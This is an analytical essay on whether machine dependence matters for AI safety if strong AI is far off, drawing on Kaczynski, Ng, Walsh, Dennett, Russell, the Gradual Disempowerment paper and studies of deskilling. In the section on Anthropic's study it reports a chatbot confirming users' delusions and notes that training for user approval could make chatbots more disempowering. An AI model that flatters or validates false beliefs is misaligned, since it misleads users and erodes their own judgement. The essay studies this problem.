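# If Strong AI Is Centuries Away, Does It Matter to AI Safety Now?

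## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Machine dependence means relying on machines' decisions so heavily that people or institutions can no longer practically do without the machines or overrule them. It is one of the older worries in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. A common reply is that the danger would be real with strong AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, but that strong AI needs so many fundamental breakthroughs that it is centuries away. On this view, people who work on AI safety today can ignore the problem.

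The best-known statement of the worry comes from *Industrial Society and Its Future*, a 1995 manifesto by Theodore Kaczynski. Kaczynski was a former mathematics professor who killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995 (Moen, 2019, *The Unabomber's Ethics*). The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted a passage from the manifesto in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), naming its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a preprint that Kurzweil gave him in 1998. It troubled him enough that he reprinted it in his Wired article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Joy, 2000). One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he still "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

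The passage supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. Either people keep control of these machines, in which case Kaczynski expects a small elite to hold that control, or they let the machines decide for themselves. The dependence argument concerns the second case. Because machines' decisions give better results than people's, people leave more and more decisions to the machines. Society meanwhile grows more complex, until nobody is able to make the decisions that keep the system running. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski says outright that he expects people to drift into this position, rather than voluntarily transfer power to the machines or lose it in a machine revolt.

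The passage opens by supposing strong AI, so a reader who sets it aside because strong AI is far off is reading it as written. The later steps, however, can happen one decision at a time. To hand over a decision, a person only needs a machine that is better at that decision, even if it is hopeless at everything else. In Moen's summary, Kaczynski told a similar story about cars, which have no intelligence at all: they were useful at first, then cities grew in ways that made life hard for pedestrians, so more people had to buy one. His later book adds competition to the mechanism, because groups that hold back from a technology tend to lose out to groups that don't.

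Moen rejects Kaczynski's wider theory, which covers the harms of technology but almost none of its benefits, such as vaccines or the doubling of life expectancy. But he thinks some of the worries deserve serious attention. That seems the right way to treat the passage, since whether its steps are sound doesn't depend on who wrote them.

### The dismissal

The most quoted version of the reply is Andrew Ng's. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and in 2015 he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. At a conference that year, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In the longer version quoted in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that "hundreds of years from now" Mars might be crowded and polluted and people might be dying there, but "it's just not productive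 to work on that right now".

When an interviewer asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, he gave no date but said that human-level AI needs "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". He pointed to the machine translation systems of the time, which had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn in some very different way. In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come, and that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to misallocate resources to "a phantom".

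Ng was answering a question about AI that wipes out humanity. Kaczynski's passage describes people becoming dependent on machines, none of them evil. Applying Ng's Mars remark to that dependence assumes that it, too, requires strong AI, and Ng didn't argue for that. The harm he did expect from ordinary AI was job loss.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, gives a fuller version of the part about breakthroughs in his book *2062: The World That AI Made*. In an extract published by Scroll.in, he says that computers that match humans are "at least half a century" away and that most of his colleagues agree. He adds that various breakthroughs are needed and their timing is very hard to predict, so "it might even be a century or more", in which case readers need not worry much now.

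Walsh also argues against the idea that machines could drastically shorten the wait by improving themselves. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do, but this didn't make it learn any faster. The claim of a long wait needs an argument like this, because machines that could do AI research would bring every remaining breakthrough closer.

A century or more is much less than centuries, and the year in Walsh's title was only 44 years away when the book came out. He also thought AI could be dangerous before strong AI arrives. UNSW (2018) quotes him as saying at a festival that year that he was "a little bit nervous" about where things were going, "even without machines that are very smart".

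### Whether they still hold it

Walsh has changed his view. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) wrote that Ng "had a point" in 2015, when AI was confined to the laboratory, but no longer does. He now finds it plausible that AI will match human intelligence within the lifetime of today's children, and perhaps within his own. A review in The Point (2026) of his latest book, *God AI*, reports that he expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime.

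He is still fairly calm about superintelligence. In a September 2026 CNA commentary, *How would AI kill all humans?*, he calls it "still perhaps some distance away". He ranks as most probable a scenario that doesn't require superintelligence, in which AI destroys jobs, fills public debate with misinformation and fractures politics until society breaks down.

It is unclear how much Ng's estimate for human-level AI has changed. Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) reports that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform the full breadth of human intellectual tasks, to take decades. This may not be a retreat from the "hundreds of years" in the old interview, because he used that figure for a crowded Mars and for AI that turns evil. The interviewer pointed out at the time that Ng had not answered the question about 40 years.

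Ng dismisses the danger about as firmly as before. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century, and that in September 2026 he called such warnings "much more science fiction than science". But his reasons have changed. In NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he discusses an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the code-hosting platform Hugging Face and treats it as a set of engineering problems. He compares AI to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

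That argument applies equally whether AGI is 30 or 300 years away, and it supports doing safety work now. It may be right, but it is not evidence that strong AI is centuries away. Anyone who repeats the Mars remark today is relying on an estimate that Ng no longer gives.

### The argument in full

Set out with nothing left unsaid, the dismissal has three premises:

1. Machine dependence becomes a serious worry only once AI is strong (the threshold premise).
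2. Strong AI needs so many fundamental breakthroughs that it is centuries away (the distance premise).
3. A danger centuries away should not affect what AI safety works on now (the irrelevance premise).

The conclusion is that machine dependence should not affect what AI safety works on now.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but not if any one of them is false. If people can become dependent on much weaker machines, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in an essay, we can't use strong AI's arrival date to predict when the danger starts. If strong AI might be 30 years away, the irrelevance premise doesn't apply, because it concerns dangers that are centuries off. If protection takes a very long time to build, or early choices are hard to undo, even a distant danger can call for work today, which is roughly how the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to the Mars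 remark.

If the argument fails, that removes one reason to ignore dependence, but it doesn't settle how much attention dependence deserves compared with other dangers.

The argument combines claims that serious people have made separately. Neither Ng nor Walsh has defended all of it. Walsh never accepted the threshold premise, and Ng's remark was about something else. The argument is still worth testing because each premise is somewhat plausible and together they would settle the question.

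### What "centuries away" can mean

The argument depends on what "centuries" means, which is ambiguous. Someone who says it may be giving a best guess, as the economist Robin Hanson did, and a best guess leaves room for earlier dates. If a forecaster's median is 200 years and they think every year carries the same chance of success, the chance of strong AI within 50 years is 1 − 2^(−50/200), or about 16 per cent. A sceptic can fairly answer that many breakthroughs have to come one after another, which bunches the likely dates more closely around the median and makes an early arrival less likely. But that answer depends on knowing roughly how many breakthroughs are missing and how fast they come.

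"Centuries" may also mean that there is practically no chance of strong AI in, say, the next hundred years. The irrelevance premise depends on this reading, because planners can hardly ignore a danger as too distant if it has a one-in-six chance of arriving within 50 years. But Ng and Walsh base their case on the claim that nobody can predict breakthroughs, and an unpredictable breakthrough can come early as well as late.

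People who say "centuries" are sometimes declining to guess. Ng's fuller version was "maybe thousands of years from now—I don't know". Walsh quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying in 2024 that it would be "maybe 10 or 100 years from now". These answers are honest, but they don't justify planning as though the long end of the range were correct. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in an interview recorded in July 2026. The summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) includes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the errors he discusses. The interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Ord's median for a closely related milestone is 2038, though Ord cannot rule out its arriving within nine months.

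In conversation, people can easily slide from one reading of the argument to another. When challenged, a sceptic can say "nobody knows", which is easy to defend, and then draw a conclusion that requires near-certainty that strong AI is centuries away.

### What would have to arrive

Estimates of when strong AI will arrive also differ because people define it differently. "Strong AI" here describes ability. Fortune (2025) also uses "strong" to mean intelligence at or above the human level, and treats AGI as the more common name for it. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, define AGI as a stage at which a system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and note that academics have not agreed on exactly what would qualify.

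In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that companies promising AGI within a few quarters usually set a much lower standard for it. He proposes a test in which a judge devises several days of computer work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking the calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a different claim, that a suitably programmed machine truly has a mind. Searle was sitting with Joy in that hotel bar in 1998, and he objected to Kurzweil that robots could not be conscious. Whether he was right doesn't affect the question of dependence, because people can come to rely on machines that have no inner life, and already do.

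High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. It usually means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2017 survey of 849 experts and non-experts, however, Walsh defined HLMI as computers that perform human professions as well as humans do, according to the *Timeline of AI timelines*. That definition is easier to meet because it requires only parity and leaves out cost, so dates given for one definition do not apply to the other.

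Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Ord's date of 2038 is for this milestone, though he defines it differently, as AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. A system might transform the economy and still fail at things any child can do. So someone can consistently believe that strong AI is centuries away and that transformative AI is not, but they would then have to say which matters for dependence.

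### Which evidence bears on which premise

The threshold premise is partly a conceptual question about what it takes to lose the practical ability to refuse a machine's decision. Experiments and field studies are also relevant, because researchers can observe how people behave with machines far weaker than strong AI and whether those people keep their skills and judgement.

Evidence on whether strong AI is centuries away includes past forecasts about AI and other technologies, and surveys that ask researchers when they expect it. Mathematical models can show how long the wait for many breakthroughs is likely to be and how much it might vary. Measured progress on the abilities that sceptics said AI lacked is a more direct check, since it shows whether the supposed gaps are closing.

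Decision theory bears on the irrelevance premise because it addresses how much a delay should count, what to do about small chances of an early arrival, and when to start work that takes decades. Ng's complaint about misallocated resources also bears on this premise. He makes the factual claim that concern about a distant danger takes attention and money away from nearer ones, and studies of public attention can test at least the part about attention.

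## Whether dependence on machines requires strong AI

In *The Singularity*, a short essay written for the website Edge in 2015, Dennett said the fear of an AI takeover had "the earmarks of an urban legend". But he also feared that people were about to hand control of their civilisation to machines. He thought warnings about the singularity, the supposed moment when AI overtakes human intelligence and takes over the world, distracted people from this other danger, which had a "much closer tipping point" and needed no faster computers or "further breakthroughs in theory". If he was right, the threshold premise is false.

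### Clueless machines

Dennett's argument starts with harmless cases. Only a fool would do a long calculation on paper when a calculator is available, and a satellite navigation system keeps track of where you are better than you can, though it doesn't think in any meaningful sense. He extends the same reasoning to medicine. If a program diagnoses patients better than doctors do, he says, doctors are morally obliged to use it, and one who defies it invites a malpractice suit. He sees no field as clearly exempt, not even law or science. Each handover is sensible on its own, which is why he calls the process insidious.

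Dennett argues that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He has no objection to machines doing the drudgery of thought, provided that people don't overestimate the machines or let their own skills waste away, but he doubts that people will manage either. They have credited computers with understanding ever since Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA, so they will be tempted to ask machines for more than their designers intended and to trust the answers. People who no longer practise a skill also become helpless when the machine stops. He thinks society already depends on the internet so much that a crash could destroy society within days.

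For people to become dependent on a machine, it has to be good enough at one task that they stop doing it themselves, and seem clever enough that they trust it with other tasks. Dennett believed that the machines of 2015 already met that standard.

Dennett thinks machines' lack of understanding is much of the danger, whereas the sceptic takes it as a reason to think the danger is a long way off. If two hospitals give their diagnostic programs the same authority, the one with the worse program will harm more patients. A weak machine that people trust as though it were strong can therefore be worse than a strong one, although strong AI would probably bring more dependence overall, because people tend to let better machines decide more.

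Dennett's essay gives no figures for how quickly skills fade, though researchers have since begun to measure this. He says that some diagnostic systems already beat every human diagnostician, but his main example depends on IBM's Watson system turning out to be better than the experts. Where a machine is better, doctors are right to defer to it. The charge of cluelessness applies when people extend the machine's authority beyond the task at which it has proved itself, and Dennett doesn't show how often that happens.

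### Enfeeblement

Russell's version of the worry, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), involves a far more capable machine. Wiblin summarises it in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Once AI is better than people at all tasks, people may delegate everything to it and gradually become too enfeebled to make sensible choices, including about what they want AI to do.

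In the interview that follows, Russell says that curiosity and learning don't come naturally, and that a child raised by wolves doesn't learn physics. By his estimate, people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because everything would otherwise have collapsed. Schools and prizes reward learning mainly because it is useful. If machines make it useless, he thinks the culture of learning could decay very rapidly unless people work to maintain it. He compares the result to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine looks after everybody and people have little to do but listen to lectures.

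As stated, this argument does need strong AI, because people keep some practical reason to learn until machines can do everything. Russell also thought human-level AI would require several conceptual breakthroughs, and he didn't claim to know how long they would take. A defender of the threshold premise could fairly cite him.

But the incentive to learn can also disappear one skill at a time. A hospital has little reason to pay for years of training in a task that a cheap program does well. On this smaller scale, Russell's argument gives an economic reason for the decay that Dennett feared, and a narrow machine is enough to start it. Strong AI would make the problem much worse because people would have no other useful skill to learn.

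Part of Russell's remedy is to design machines that sometimes refuse to help. People don't want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a machine built to serve their preferences would at some point tell them to do things for themselves, as a parent tells a child to tie their own shoelaces. That may be good design, but a company seems unlikely to sell such a machine while a competitor offers one that will do the task.

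### Gradual disempowerment

Competition of that kind is central to the most detailed account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The paper argues that it matters more, though it is less visible, that all these systems need people in order to function.

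About 60 per cent of US economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output, so businesses need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do.

If machines can do this work, institutions have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to those that don't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Fixing one part of the problem can also make another worse. For example, a government that supports everyone whose job has gone gains economic leverage over people who used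 to have leverage over it. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment requires no single transformative advance, since people could lose influence through many small changes. But they also say that the loss comes from "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", which would require abilities nearly as broad as those of strong AI. The standard of quality is somewhat lower, because a machine can compete by being cheap. They note that people already use AI to make stories and pictures for that reason, even though the best human work is often better. Still, if machines with that breadth of ability are centuries away, so is the final stage of disempowerment.

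The process could begin much earlier. The writer Magnus Vinding, who doubts that AI will take off suddenly, argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI could come to dominate gradually, over many decades or even centuries. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how human ability could decline before machines replace it, if firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. If enough people did this, they could lose those skills even if strong AI never arrived.

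A simplified model of automation that Kulveit and colleagues present in the paper favours the threshold premise. In the model, wages rise at first and collapse only later, though still before machines can do every task. If wages are a fair measure of how much the economy needs people, partial automation could strengthen people's position for a long time, with serious trouble coming only near the end of the process. The oil states suggest the opposite, since their governments became less answerable to citizens without automation. Neither is strong enough evidence to settle whether people would lose influence steadily or late.

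Critics also doubt that people would accept this dependence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it. In that account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he thinks unlikely given how often people have fought over new technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. This shows only that resistance could fail.

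Jedlička's criticism still doesn't support the threshold premise, because he argues that the most consequential disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 comment on the paper, raises the opposite doubt, asking whether public understanding has already declined so far that society could no longer recognise the problem and organise a response.

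### One hospital

Dependence can mean that people have lost a skill, that they can't switch a machine off without great harm or expense, or that they can't overrule it. These conditions often occur together, but they don't all require the same kind of machine. An imaginary hospital with ten radiologists, each reading 50 scans a day, illustrates the difference. It buys a program that reads scans slightly better than they do and can do nothing else.

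After a few years, the radiologists rarely read a scan without help, and they get worse at it. The trainees were never good at it. This only requires a program good enough at one task that people stop practising it. The hospital can undo the damage by making its doctors read some scans unaided, as long as it starts while somebody still knows how to teach them.

Meanwhile, the program has tripled the number of scans each radiologist can handle, and the hospital has grown to take 1,500 scans a day. If the program fails, the ten radiologists can read 500 at best, and a thousand patients a day go without a result. This would happen even if none of the doctors had lost any skill, because the hospital is now too big to manage without the program. A machine needn't be intelligent at all to create this kind of dependence. In Kaczynski's example, cities grew to depend on cars in the same way.

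Suppose each scan poses a yes-or-no question, the program is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 14 per cent of scans, and a doctor who overrules the program in those cases is right about a third of the time. A manager who can trust only one of them should therefore choose the program.

Now suppose the doctor's accuracy drops to 80 per cent through lack of practice. When the doctor and the program disagree, the doctor is right only about one time in six. The case for following the program is now much stronger, even though the program hasn't improved. Eventually nobody there can responsibly overrule a program that can only read scans.

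In practice, doctors sometimes have information that a program lacks, so a sensible hospital would investigate disagreements between them instead of always following one or the other. But it can only do this if it has people who can still read a scan.

People outside the hospital can still step in. A regulator can check the program's answers against what later happened to the patients and withdraw the program if the answers are bad enough. A court can find the hospital negligent, and a legislature can change the rules. For society to lose the power to overrule machines, all of these bodies would have to rely on machines whose decisions they could no longer question. The Kaczynski passage and the end of *Gradual Disempowerment* describe this situation, which probably does require strong AI or something close to it. This is uncertain because, as Dennett points out, institutions hand over authority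 when they believe a machine is competent, and they can be wrong about that.

The threshold premise is therefore too broad. Weak machines can cause a loss of skill, make a shutdown very disruptive and leave a whole hospital unable to overrule them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, similarly lists the competency involved in gradual loss of control as "variable". These problems don't refute the narrower premise that society as a whole loses control only when AI is strong or nearly so. A sceptic can reasonably add that the hospital's troubles are a job for hospital managers and medical regulators, and that they are much smaller than the loss of human control. But they are still safety problems, and they can arise without strong AI.

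### The case that people stay in charge

The best objection to this is that people already depend on electricity. A long, widespread power cut would kill many people, yet nobody thinks electricity controls us. People can evidently depend heavily on a technology for generations without losing control to it.

The comparison with electricity shows that people haven't lost control of a system just because shutting it down would be harmful. It is less reassuring about whether people could overrule a machine's decisions, because electricity makes no judgements about patients that anyone has to decide whether to trust. Dependence on electricity is also tolerable partly because people have worked to make it so, for example by installing backup generators in hospitals.

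The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for continued human control of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They see AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they think this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

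Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains why. AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so people have many chances to shape its effects between an advance in the laboratory and its use at work. Companies must turn models into products, users must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be slow even if AI's abilities improve quickly. They also think people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. The hospital's program, for example, can't treat anyone if only doctors can order treatment.

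This is a serious answer to Kulveit and colleagues, but it doesn't support the threshold premise. If risks arise at deployment, a weak system in the wrong job can be dangerous now. Narayanan and Kapoor say that chatbots have already had harmful effects that surprised most observers. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, summarizes one from May 2025 with the line "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

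Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because Dennett, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects dependence to grow gradually. Whether people can back out later matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. They use this to show how slowly institutions adopt new technology, but it also shows how hard it can be to remove a system once other things rely on it.

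Other critics attack the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual "at first" but denies that this makes AI normal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues more concretely that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced mental work too. This is a good objection to using the Industrial Revolution as a guide to strong AI, but it applies much less to a program that reads scans, whose users have plenty of other work to do.

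Narayanan has kept to his position, with one condition. In a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework holds unless and until a discontinuity occurs, for instance through self-improving AI. He says in the accompanying slides that he is not losing sleep over that possibility.

But people will stay in control only if they work at it. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a prescription as much as a prediction. They prescribe resilience, the capacity to adapt quickly to harms that nobody foresaw. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (May 2026), they argue that resilience is a better response to AI risks than extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. They also acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

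## Experiments and field studies of reliance on present AI

In principle, a program that can only read scans could cause doctors to lose their skill. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether real AI systems have effects like this, often by taking the AI away and seeing how well people do without it.

To measure what people can do on their own, researchers have to take the AI away, because the results people get with AI combine their own ability with the machine's. They also need a fair comparison. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a flawed one, in which students scored much higher on assignments they could do with AI than on supervised exams they sat without it. The exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so nobody can tell how much of the gap was due to AI.

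### Pupils and trainees

A randomised trial avoids that problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and would give them the answer. Others used GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints but withheld the answer. The rest practised with no AI. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

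KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils who worked alone, but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Pupils with the tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but their test scores matched those of pupils who had worked alone.

Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", a word from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. A pupil who can ask for the answer can skip the work that teaches. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and most of the harm disappeared. But pupils with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils without a chatbot and still learned no more, which suggests that they relied heavily on the hints.

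Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani works, reports that the pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, even the strongest among them. People who don't notice that they have failed to learn something have no reason to change how they use AI.

This is good evidence that present AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. Its main weakness is that it covers four sessions at one school. Over a year, pupils might have learned to use the chatbot more sensibly, or fallen further behind.

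Students usually choose for themselves whether to have a chatbot explain material or write for them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI while university students studied unfamiliar material and wrote about it. About 70 per cent of those allowed to use AI did so in the first session, and 56 per cent of that group had it explain a concept, which was the most common use. But the share of their text that a detector flagged as machine-written also rose by 22 percentage points, so some of them probably had AI write for them as well. Those allowed to use AI enjoyed the work about 11 per cent more, which matters for dependence because students are likely to keep using a tool they like, whether or not it teaches them much.

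*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* lists a trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with 64 professionals. It classes the trial as randomised, but says the researchers only observed how participants used the AI. Such a trial can measure the average effect of access to AI. It is weaker evidence about which habits protect learning, because people who ask for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

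People can also retain what they learn from AI. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a study of what happens when AI services fail, cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents. Agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace even when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned some of its methods.

The type of work may explain why the agents learned and the Turkish pupils didn't. Support agents deal with similar complaints every day, so they come to remember the good answers they repeat. Mathematics tests contain new problems, so pupils can't reuse the solutions they copied. This explanation is speculative, since no trial described here varied the type of task. Outages are usually short, so we don't know how long the agents would have kept up their pace without the assistant.

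### Doctors who already had the skill

The Turkish pupils failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. To find out whether AI weakens existing skills, researchers need to study people who were good at the job before AI was introduced.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 examinations, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced a system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

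The study's main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma. In roughly the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The drop is probably not just chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

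It is less certain that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. And the average number of advanced adenomas found per patient barely changed.

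In the examinations with AI, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before AI was introduced. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. The doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection in all examinations, with or without AI.

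Budzyń and colleagues favour the first possibility. They conclude that trials showing better detection with AI may have compared it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. If so, hospitals have overestimated what they gain from the system.

Even if AI did cause the drop, doctors probably did not forget in three months what they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them, and another in which readers of breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. Lapses of attention are bad for patients, but a hospital could probably correct them much faster than it could retrain doctors who had lost the skill.

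However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal". Overall, the evidence makes deskilling among experienced doctors a reasonable worry, but doesn't establish that it happens. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for one period with AI and one without. Such a trial would deal with the problem of the changing workload.

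### People who hand over their judgement

People can keep all their skills and still let a machine make their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic. Their two outside co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

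They count a person as disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. They deliberately exclude most deskilling. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation has lost a skill but is not disempowered under this definition.

A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or important personal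 decisions were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have taken actions that weren't true to themselves. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, and made remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always return to the chatbot to say so.

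The study also rated how much users relied on the AI. It counted reliance as severe when the user could not get through the day without the AI. Severe reliance appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations but fewer than one in 300. Conversations that showed more reliance were also more likely to show potential for disempowerment.

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use. So people were mostly ceding judgement about their own lives rather than about the work that economies and governments depend on.

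Rates this low are hard to measure accurately. The rating model agreed with human raters to within one step more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-step scale one step can separate moderate from severe. Also, if the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

It is also difficult to estimate how many people are affected from the share of conversations. Suppose each user has 20 conversations a week. If the severe cases were spread evenly across users, about one user in 66 would have one in any given week. If a few troubled people account for most of them, the share of users affected would be far smaller, but those people would be in much deeper trouble. The study analysed single transcripts, so its results fit either possibility. It also doesn't compare Claude's users with people who take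 the same problems to a friend or a horoscope.

Two further findings suggest the problem may not correct itself. In conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its chatbot to win approval could make it more disempowering without meaning to. These ratings are small-scale evidence of the commercial pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

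### When the service fails

AI services sometimes stop working, which lets researchers study dependence without persuading anyone to give up AI. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that a sudden loss of access affects every user at once, so users' own choices distort the comparison less than in studies of adoption. People choose when to start using AI, and those who start early may differ from those who wait.

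Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 provided early evidence on reliance. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of the ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who used data on 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. During the ban, experienced developers were about as productive overall as before, though slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. These results are close to the opposite of what dependence would produce, but ChatGPT was only five months old, so people had had little time to build their work around it.

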